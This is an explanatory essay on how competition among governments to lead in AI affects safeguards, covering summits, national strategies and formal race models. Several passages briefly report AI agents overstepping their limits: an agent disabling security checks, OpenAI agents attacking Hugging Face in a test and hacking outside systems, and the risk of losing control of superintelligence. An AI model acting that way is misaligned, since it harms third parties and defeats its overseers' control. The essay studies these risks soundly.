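# Competition among governments to lead in AI and the neglect of safeguards

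## What governments compete for and what safeguards are

Governments compete to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect it to bring economic growth, stronger armed forces and influence over other countries. A country can lead by building the most capable systems, by owning the companies and the compute (chips, data centres and electricity) behind them, or by using AI more widely than others do. The United States and China are the main rivals in building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many other governments have narrower aims. Safeguards are measures that prevent, detect or limit harm from AI, and they range from research on how models work to legal duties and emergency plans. Critics of the competition say that governments devote far less money, legislation and attention to safeguards than to getting ahead.

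### The gains that governments seek

The British government hopes AI will increase economic growth. In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, delivered in June 2026, Reeves told business leaders that AI could raise Britain's productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over the coming decade, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. She put the possible gain at up to £140 billion of extra output by 2035. The top of the OECD's range is more than three times the bottom, so the larger figure is more a hope than a forecast. Reeves wants Britain to lead in using AI, whoever builds it, by adopting it faster than any other member of the G7, the group of large rich democracies.

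Growth also raises tax revenue, although Reeves made no promise about it in that speech. Paul Armstrong's column *Reeves is betting big on AI, but does the public back her?* relays the journalist Fraser Nelson's argument that the Chancellor is gambling on a productivity surge large enough to lift tax receipts and stabilise the public debt. Armstrong doubts that Britain has the skills and public support to achieve this.

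Military and intelligence strength is the second gain. The US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. It instructs commanders to work on the principle that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people intend it to do. The department wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute. One project aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours. Another aims to develop AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, for planning campaigns and carrying out strikes. In its public announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration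 Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the department said its goal was to become the world's "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force".

Governments also want control over technical standards, supply chains and who depends on whom. The White House says on its *AI Action Plan* web page that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". President Trump turned this idea into policy in a July 2025 executive order, which commits the United States to promoting exports of complete packages of American AI technology and reducing other countries' dependence on AI from American adversaries (Federal Register, 2025). A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on another country's chips and models cannot easily switch, which gives the supplier leverage over it.

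Countries on the buying side have drawn the same conclusion, and many now pursue what they call AI sovereignty, the capacity to make their own decisions about the AI within their borders. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts the state-backed supercomputers that this has produced. The number in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, while South Asia had 2.

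### From the Chinese plan of 2017 to the New Delhi summit

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. According to the English text in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), Chinese AI was to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The planners presented these goals as catching up, writing that the leading developed countries had already made AI a major national strategy while China still lacked high-end chips, original theory and enough top talent. They also wrote that China must minimise the risks of the technology, and set 2025 as the date by which it should be able to assess and control the security of AI systems. One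 of the earliest national AI plans thus called for both leadership and safeguards, and the dispute since then has been about how much weight to give each.

The United States followed with an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI in February 2019, and dozens of other governments wrote their own strategies. Stanford HAI found that by 2024 more than half of newly adopted strategies came from emerging economies. Recent additions include Ethiopia, Ghana, Nepal and Jamaica. These counts don't measure how much of the published strategies governments have carried out.

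Early international meetings on AI focused on its dangers. In November 2023 the British government hosted 27 other countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit. Both the United States and China signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which said that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop tests and risk-based policies at home. Even then, they added that regulation should be proportionate and friendly to innovation.

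Fifteen months later, in Paris, the hosts had renamed the event the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance opened his speech by dropping the earlier theme. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", he said, but about "AI opportunity" (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Others had moved in the same direction, according to the Associated Press report *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, defended the EU's AI law but promised to cut red tape, and announced that a European investment initiative had reached €200 billion. President Macron of France said, "We're in the race".

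More than 60 countries, including China, signed a closing statement that still called for AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy. The United States and Britain declined to sign. The change of tone poorly reflected what governments were doing at home. The first bans under the EU's AI Act came into force that same month, and several other jurisdictions passed AI laws later that year.

The next host, India, held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time the United States and China both endorsed the result. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations signed a declaration that contained voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described a week heavy on investment, which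 disappointed some who had hoped middle powers would gain a larger say. The summits at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi each ended in a non-binding declaration that China accepted. Britain, which convened the first of them, has since taken up the language of competition, in a March 2026 press release titled *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*.

### States and companies

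"The AI race" often refers to two contests at once. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and their Chinese counterparts compete for customers, investors and staff. Governments compete for growth, military strength and influence. The contests overlap because companies build nearly all frontier AI. The US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, by Stanford HAI's count, while private investors in the United States put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025 alone.

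A company's success is not the same as its country's. Google DeepMind began in London but belongs to an American corporation, so Britain can claim some of the development work but no ownership. OpenAI's data-centre project, Stargate, has partnerships with the United Arab Emirates, India, Norway and several other states, which all hope the American firm's expansion will help them make greater use of AI.

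Governments act on the companies in four main ways, and each of them can add or remove safeguards.

Governments fund AI companies. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit had made three equity investments by June 2026, and Rachel Reeves announced £150 million of public capital for a fund that backs AI hardware firms.

Governments exempt AI companies from rules. The White House plan of July 2025, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), proposes to spare many data centres a full environmental review. It also proposes that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, so states with strict rules may receive less.

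Governments buy from AI companies, and a large customer can dictate terms. The Department of War told its officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to obtain models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A company that forbids certain uses of its model would have to give up that safeguard to win the contract.

Governments also regulate AI. Since August 2025, the EU has required companies that offer general-purpose models to disclose information about them. Companies must also assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models. China requires labels on AI-generated content.

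These ties give governments a reason to treat rules for a company as a disadvantage for the country. Adamson and Madhani reported that Vance complained in Paris of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology firms. He treated European regulation as a matter between states.

### Kinds of harm and kinds of safeguard

AI can lead to harm in three ways. People may use it to do harm on purpose, for instance to produce sexual images of children; Britain announced in February 2025 that it would outlaw tools made for this. Harm may also be accidental, as when diagnostic software misreads a scan and a doctor acts on the result. Finally, an AI agent may act outside its instructions. For example, an agent told to make a firm's website faster might switch off the security checks because they slow the site down. This differs from deliberate misuse because nobody intended the harm,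 and from a simple malfunction because the agent was carrying out its task, but by a method nobody had approved.

The UK government and its guests at Bletchley used a broader division, between intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control". The finer division is useful because the remedies differ. The threat of prison may deter a fraudster but does nothing to prevent a misread scan. Careful testing may catch faulty scanner software, but a model that passes every accuracy test can still write convincing fraudulent letters. Some cases also fit more than one category, such as when a criminal uses an agent and it goes further than the criminal intended.

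Safeguards are easiest to sort by what they do. Some prevent harm. The EU's first bans, in force since February 2025, cover certain uses of AI in predictive policing and emotion recognition. Others help detect harm, such as a California law of September 2025 that requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, meaning recorded events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. A third kind limits the damage. The American plan in AGORA's copy would have federal agencies add AI failures to the playbooks their cybersecurity teams follow in an emergency, so that essential services keep running. A fourth kind repairs harm. The Take It Down Act, a US law of May 2025, strengthens the means of removing intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes.

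Research helps with all of these, since failures that no one understands are hard to prevent or detect. The White House concedes in the same plan that specialists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against attempts to trick the system, on the grounds that the armed forces cannot make full use of systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. A government can therefore want safeguards to help it lead as well as to protect the public.

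### Externalities and public goods

Much of the argument about AI competition relies on two ideas from economics, and a row of seven terraced houses can illustrate both.

Each house has a chimney, and a dirty chimney can start a fire that spreads along the row. Sweeping one costs £80. It saves the owner an expected £50 in fire damage and each of the six neighbours an expected £10. The total benefit to the row is £110, so the sweeping is worth doing. But an owner who considers only their own £50 benefit will leave the chimney dirty. The neighbours' £60 is an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the person who makes it.

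Now suppose the street's seven households could buy a fire hydrant for £600. It would be worth £150 to each household, or £1,050 in total. No household will buy it alone, and each would like the others to pay, because the hydrant protects every house on the street whether or not its owner contributed. Economists call this a public good because nobody can be excluded from the benefit and protecting one household doesn't reduce the protection available to the others.

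A country that puts an AI system into use before anyone has tested it properly keeps most of the gain in speed, while some of the damage from a failure may fall on other countries. When a country pays for research on how to test models and publishes it, rivals can use the results just as freely. A local council can order residents to sweep their chimneys and tax them all to pay for a fire hydrant, but no authority has that power over governments, so they must agree on safeguards among themselves or go without.

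The example also shows where the reasoning can fail. If a chimney fire would cost the owner £200 instead of £50, the owner will pay for the sweep out of self-interest. Whether the reasoning applies to AI therefore depends on how much of the harm from a careless policy falls on the country that adopts it, and people who accept the same economics can disagree on that factual question.

### Three views

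There are three main views about the competition and its effect on safeguards. The first is that rivalry makes governments neglect safety, because each fears that being careful will make it fall behind. The second is that leading is the best protection, because the leading country can set the rules and defend itself against other countries' AI systems. The third is that "race" is the wrong description, because countries want different things from AI and there may be no point at which one of them wins.

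## The case that rivalry makes governments neglect safety

People who blame rivalry for weak safeguards usually reason from four premises. The gains from building the most capable AI go mainly to the country that gets there first. The harm from a failure falls on everyone, including countries that were careful. Safeguards take time. And no government can count on its rivals to spend that time too. If all four hold, each government will choose less safety than it would if they could all decide together, and it won't gain a lead by doing so, because its rivals will do the same.

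### The four premises

The claim about gains is strongest when leadership means being the first to build a very powerful AI system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, might help to design its own successors. On this view, each generation would speed up the next, and a country that began a few months ahead could become impossible to catch. The claim is much weaker when leadership means using AI. If British hospitals save money with AI, for example, they go on saving it after French hospitals do the same.

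In the *International AI Safety Report*, the main authority on shared harm, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI system may do harm in countries other than the one that produced it. They also expect developers to invest less in safety when harm is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report.

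When a disaster would be worldwide, its size can drop out of a government's decision about whether to deploy first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows this for a race in which rivals choose when to deploy. Suppose a government believes that a powerful system carries a 20% risk of a disaster that would mean a loss of 100 for it, whoever deploys the system, and that deploying first brings an expected gain of 8. Deploying first is then worth 8 − 20 = −12, and letting the rival go first is worth −20. If the disaster were twice as bad, the figures would be −32 and −40, and deploying first would still be better by 8. Both governments would have preferred that nobody deploy. The result depends on each being sure that the other will deploy an equally risky system regardless.

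The third premise is that safety work slows developers down. A developer that tests a model for three months releases it three months later than it otherwise could, and may lose customers to a less careful firm in the meantime. Rendall and colleagues think AGI, too, is quicker and easier to build without regard for safety.

Competition doesn't ruin safety in every industry, which is why the fourth premise matters. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe how a "race to the bottom" works among companies. One cuts its testing and gains ground, the others cut theirs to keep up, and all of them end up with less testing and roughly the positions they started from. Drug makers also compete to reach the market first, but they rarely do this. Grey and Segerie explain that regulators reject drugs without extensive safety tests, careless firms face huge legal claims, and doctors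 and patients prefer medicines with a good record. A drug company can test without losing ground because the law makes its competitors test as well, but governments have no regulator above them to impose such a requirement.

### How its holders put it

Bengio and colleagues apply the argument to governments cautiously. They write that countries "may face trade-offs" between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that could slow it down, particularly if they perceive that other countries are not adopting comparable measures. This leaves open whether any government has given up a safeguard for that reason. The perception could also be wrong, so a government could relax its rules in response to recklessness it has only imagined in a rival.

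Rendall and colleagues go further, arguing that a country that races runs a triple risk of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. A race may provoke a war because it speeds up the automation of weapons, makes each side's strength hard to judge and gives a country that fears falling behind a reason to strike early. Specialists disagree about the risk of war. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Brundage argues that unbridled competition invites disaster, while Kreps thinks that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

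The third danger has most to do with safeguards. Rendall and colleagues fear that people could permanently lose control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A race would leave less time to work out how to make such systems do what people intend, and would draw money and staff away from that work. American and Chinese scientists would find it harder to cooperate on safety, and the secrecy that comes with racing would stifle public debate. Developers would also disagree about what was safe enough, so the least cautious could decide for everyone.

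This is a warning about a race that could begin. In their view, China does not yet appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China. If they are right about China, rivalry can explain American neglect of superintelligence risks only through what Americans believe, or find it useful to say, about China.

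Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that two "barely controlled AI races" are already under way, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. He quotes American officials reasoning much as the argument predicts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if the United States does not win in AI, "then it's game over". In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary government reviews of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that". He signed a weaker version on 2 June. But Ferguson also cites a Politico report that Trump postponed the order because David Sacks, the White House's former AI "czar", opposed it, so competition with China may have been the public justification for a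 decision made for other reasons.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expressed the argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

In the model, n teams, which could be companies or countries, race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

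Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. It ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bessent's "game over" would put e close to 1. The model doesn't cover values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

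The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ = 1, abandoning all its precautions speeds a team up as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

Suppose there are two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning, and any victory is safe. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of finishing first rises to 59.5% and its chance of winning safely rises from 50% to 53.6%, so the team benefits from the cut. Its best choice against a fully safe rival is about 0.82. The rival's best reply to 0.82 is 0.70, the best reply to 0.70 is 0.62, and the cuts continue, each smaller than the last, until both teams reach 0.5.

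At that point, a further cut would leave a team worse off. A team that dropped to 0.4 would again raise its chance of finishing first to 59.5%, but its chance of winning safely would fall from 25% to 23.8%. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Each team still has an even chance of finishing first, but its chance of winning safely has halved.

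The general formula comes from the same comparison. Suppose all n teams choose the safety level s and one of them considers cutting it by a tiny amount ε.

1. The cut changes the result only if the team's strongest rival was ahead by less than ε. This happens with probability of about ε/μ, however many teams there are.
2. A win gained in this way is worth s to the team, where the rival's win would have been worth (1 − e)s. The difference is e·s, so the expected benefit of the cut is ε·e·s/μ.
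3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now less safe by ε. The expected cost of the cut is therefore ε/n.
4. Teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost, so e·s/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(n·e). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With μ = 1 and an enmity (e) of 1, two teams each choose a safety level (s) of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by being reckless. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they choose complete safety, because beating the other team is worth too little to justify reducing it.

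Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that governments and companies could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects, which would also reduce the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model and shows that if every competitor promised to give away part of any enormous profits, the effect would be the same as lowering enmity, because losing would be less bad.

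Under the same formula, rivalry does no damage when differences in skill matter enough. If μ is 2 instead of 1, even two teams with maximum enmity choose complete safety, because skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. A government with a large lead in capability and safeguards that barely slow it down is close to this case, whatever it thinks of its rivals.

### Why more information can raise the risk

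These figures assume that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more, and found that ignorance is always the safest condition in their model. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
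| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When a team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(n·e − e + 1), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. For the two teams in the top row, this is x/2. The most capable team possible chooses 0.5, the same level it would have chosen without knowing its capability, and every weaker team takes more risk because it is otherwise unlikely to win. People seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a laboratory race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

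When teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it chooses. If it leads by 0.3 and e = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose 0.4, its competitor could overtake it by dropping to just below 0.1, and would rather accept that slim chance of success than lose. With a lead of 0.01, the most capable team would choose almost no safety.

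The biggest change is in the bottom row of the table, where the risk for two moderately hostile teams rises from zero to 56% once each learns its own strength. Taken literally, this is an argument against governments finding out how advanced their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs. A later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets two firms change their speed at any moment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites its finding that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a moderate pace. Ignorance may therefore reduce risk only in a race where everyone chooses once.

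### What the model leaves out

Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they can see some of what a rival does one year and respond the next. Bova and colleagues list other things competitors do that the model omits, such as lobbying, collaborating, disclosing information, monitoring one another, and rewarding or punishing each other in related areas. Any of these could make restraint more attractive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for instance, describes conditions under which two evenly matched firms both pause, as long as their technology is not too far ahead of safety research.

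Most harm is also partial, whereas a disaster in the model destroys the whole value of AI for every team. Bova and colleagues point out that the model could also describe a disaster from which society recovers, such as the breakdown of critical infrastructure, if it hurts all the competitors equally. Actual harm is seldom spread so evenly. The model overstates the danger if a careless country suffers most of the damage itself, but understates it if most of the damage falls abroad, because that country has less reason to be careful than the winner in the model, which suffers from any disaster it causes.

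Under the scoring rule, every increase in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. A reader on the web forum LessWrong objected in the discussion *AI Arms Race*, suggesting to Armstrong that developers would need at least some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. The White House similarly argues for interpretability research on the grounds that the armed forces need predictable systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can keep competition from reducing safety. Safeguards whose benefits make up for the lost speed should survive a race. The argument that rivalry leads to neglect applies to the other safeguards, such as a long delay to look for a rare but catastrophic fault.

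Finally, the model leaves out governments, the omission that matters most for state policy. The same reader proposed adding a regulator. If five companies, three in one country and two in another, all have e = 1 and μ = 1, they choose a safety level of 0.2 when left to themselves. If each government could make its companies act as a single team, there would be two teams, and they would choose 0.5. A government can also copy the drug regulators and require the same tests of every company in its territory. Domestic firms would then no longer push one another to skip tests, and only the pressure from abroad would remain. So when a government imposes no such rules, some of its companies' neglect of safety comes from domestic competition that it could have prevented.

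### When the argument would describe real governments

The argument applies to real governments only if coming second would leave them much worse off, or if they believe it would. A country that would catch up within six months and enjoy much the same benefits has little reason to take large risks.

The argument also assumes that safeguards use up a substantial part of a country's lead. If testing takes three weeks and the nearest rival is eight months behind, the leader can test and remain ahead. A three-week delay could decide a race between two countries that are level, so the argument applies best to close contests.

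The argument that rivalry makes governments neglect safety requires that enough of the harm fall on other countries, or seem likely to happen whatever a single government does. An AI agent that escapes its developers' control and spreads across borders could meet both conditions, while a faulty benefits system that wrongly cuts off a country's own pensioners meets neither.

Governments must also expect their rivals to be careless, and the remedy depends on why this worries them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that AI competition is one. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each country would choose restraint if it were confident that the other would too. If they are right, governments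 neglect safety out of mistrust, and good evidence of a rival's restraint could persuade them to show restraint themselves.

Last, rivalry can make a government neglect a safeguard only if the government would otherwise want it. Some politicians oppose rules for AI because they distrust regulation, because companies have lobbied them, or because they don't believe in the danger. If a government would reject a rule even after its rivals had adopted it, rivalry is not the reason it neglects safety.

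## The case that leading is the best protection

Some people accept that rivalry puts safeguards under pressure and still want their own country to build the most capable AI first, because they think falling behind is the greater danger. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Using it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure before anyone had fixed its flaws.

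The strongest form of the argument is that dangerous capabilities will arrive no matter who builds them. A country that holds back alone doesn't prevent them, and its laws don't bind the country that overtakes it. The country that held back would then have to defend itself against systems it doesn't understand, under technical standards its rival wrote.

People use the argument that leading is the best protection to support two very different policies. President Trump and his adviser David Sacks want few new rules, because they think existing law and the companies' own interests make AI safe enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to be far enough ahead that its developers can slow down when AI becomes dangerous without falling behind. All three want to stay ahead of China, but if the United States built a long lead and its developers never slowed down,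 it would have met Trump's goal and not Amodei's.

### Existing law and self-interest

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement from Trump that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. When the plan came out, Sacks said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). If dominance keeps the country secure, a rule that slows American developers makes the country less secure, whatever else the rule does. The plan therefore tells federal agencies to remove regulations that may hold AI back, although its goals are not binding, according to the law firm MWE's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*.

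Trump restated the position in September 2026, after Amodei called for slower development and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with him. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that the president accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics. He wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins", and said winning would help address the risks. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He added that people were worried only because the United States was so far ahead, and told them, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’*). He also claimed that the industry was already regulated (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

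These remarks explain why Trump wants the lead, but not how it would prevent harm. Sacks, who left the post of AI czar in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, has a fuller answer. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes Sacks's view that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies. Sacks told them they are free to slow down if they think they are moving too fast. He refused to suspend antitrust law, which restricts coordination between competitors, "so you can form a cartel", and he opposed any government approval process that would replace liability.

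In a Bloomberg interview relayed by 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese news report, Sacks said that making a safe product was a company's basic duty and not something to trade for legal exemptions. He would accept some standards for transparency and auditing if the auditors were truly independent of the companies.

The example of the terraced houses shows why liability could work without inspectors. If the owner of a dirty chimney has to pay for fire damage next door, they face the neighbours' expected loss of £60 as well as their own £50, so an £80 sweep is worth the money.

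But a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $20 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $300 billion of damage. The expected damage is $3 billion, but the firm's expected loss is only 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. It would turn down a $500 million safeguard that removed the risk, even though this would reduce the expected damage by six times the safeguard's cost. Liability should work better on the largest developers, such as OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Even then, victims must be able to trace the harm to the company and sue it, which is harder when they live abroad.

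Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause. But in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026) he objects to using liability as an argument against regulation, since liability is of little use without rules suited to AI. The European Union is combining liability with regulation. From 9 December 2026 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims need not prove negligence, and its AI Act will continue to apply.

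Sacks has a partial ally in the lawyer Zephyr Teachout, who complains in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies want immunity from the laws against collusion. But she also objects to their campaign to override state laws. The administration is closer to the companies on that point, since its plan could cost states with strict AI rules federal money. Existing law offers weaker protection if the federal government discourages states from adding to it.

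Sacks's invitation to slow down voluntarily also ignores the pressure that companies put on one another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls a race among a few unrestrained companies a recipe for the worst outcomes and doubts that the industry should police itself. Sacks replied at the end of September, when six companies signed a White House safety accord and he said they were "accepting responsibility".

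### How a lead could buy time

Amodei thinks a slowdown would help most if it came late. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that when people proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. Studying the dangers of AI on those models, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

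A lead can provide some of that time. Suppose the leader will be able to build a dangerous system in 24 months and the laggard in 30. The leader can then spend up to six months making the system safe before the laggard has one too. There are two ways to double this margin:

| | Leader can build it | Laggard can build it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Leader speeds up | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
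| Laggard slows down | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |

If the leader speeds up, it gains six more months to study a powerful model, which matters if Amodei is right about the bacteria. But the danger begins sooner, and the laggard still builds one in month 30. If the laggard slows down instead, the leader gains the same six months without anyone having to hurry.

People who hold this view therefore count export controls as a safeguard. The best chips for training frontier AI come from companies in the United States and allied countries. Refusing to sell them to China should slow its developers without speeding up American ones. Security against theft has a similar purpose, because a trained model is a large file of numbers, and a spy who copied it could wipe out a lead that took a year to build.

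In May 2026, however, Anthropic put the American lead over China at several months or more, and hoped that stricter policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would use up even that longer lead. He says that the United States can keep its lead under coordinated pacing, but this can be true only if something slows Chinese developers as well. In addition to chip controls, his plan would therefore place outside evaluators inside each company, have companies in democracies agree on common limits, and have governments seek an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wants the United States to pursue that agreement while "holding the line on export controls".

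The argument fails if China would have been just as careful, if the United States can't keep its lead, or if it would never use the lead to slow down.

### Would China be less careful?

Anthropic's evidence is mostly about protection against misuse. The company reports that by 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model, using a common technique for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers also often let anyone download their models, and users can then remove any safeguards.

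That is a large gap, but we can learn little from it about agents that act outside their instructions. Some of the best-known failures of that kind involve American companies. Amodei writes that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. American companies may have more capable agents and disclose more of what goes wrong, so these cases don't prove that they are more careless, but the cases do make it hard to assume that American companies will be careful if they lead.

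Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026) he calls Amodei's case for the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Anthropic answers that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, watch minorities in Xinjiang and hack foreign companies. Authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to enforce their orders, and powerful AI could free them from that limit.

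This is a serious reason to fear a Chinese lead, but it concerns how the party would use AI that works as intended. A government can persecute its citizens and still fear losing control of its AI systems. China's 2017 plan included a deadline for being able to assess and control the security of AI. There is therefore stronger evidence that China would use frontier AI for repression than that it would build it recklessly.

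### Can the United States keep its lead?

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips, would make 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

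Critics say the controls push China to make its own chips and get more out of the ones it has. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on a domestic chip industry years before the controls began and still can't make enough advanced chips. More efficient methods don't solve this shortage either, because researchers need compute to discover them.

The objection that the chip controls leak is harder to answer. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which the controls don't prevent because they cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic regards these as loopholes that Congress and the administration can close. Closing them depends on politics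 as much as technology, and the same government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

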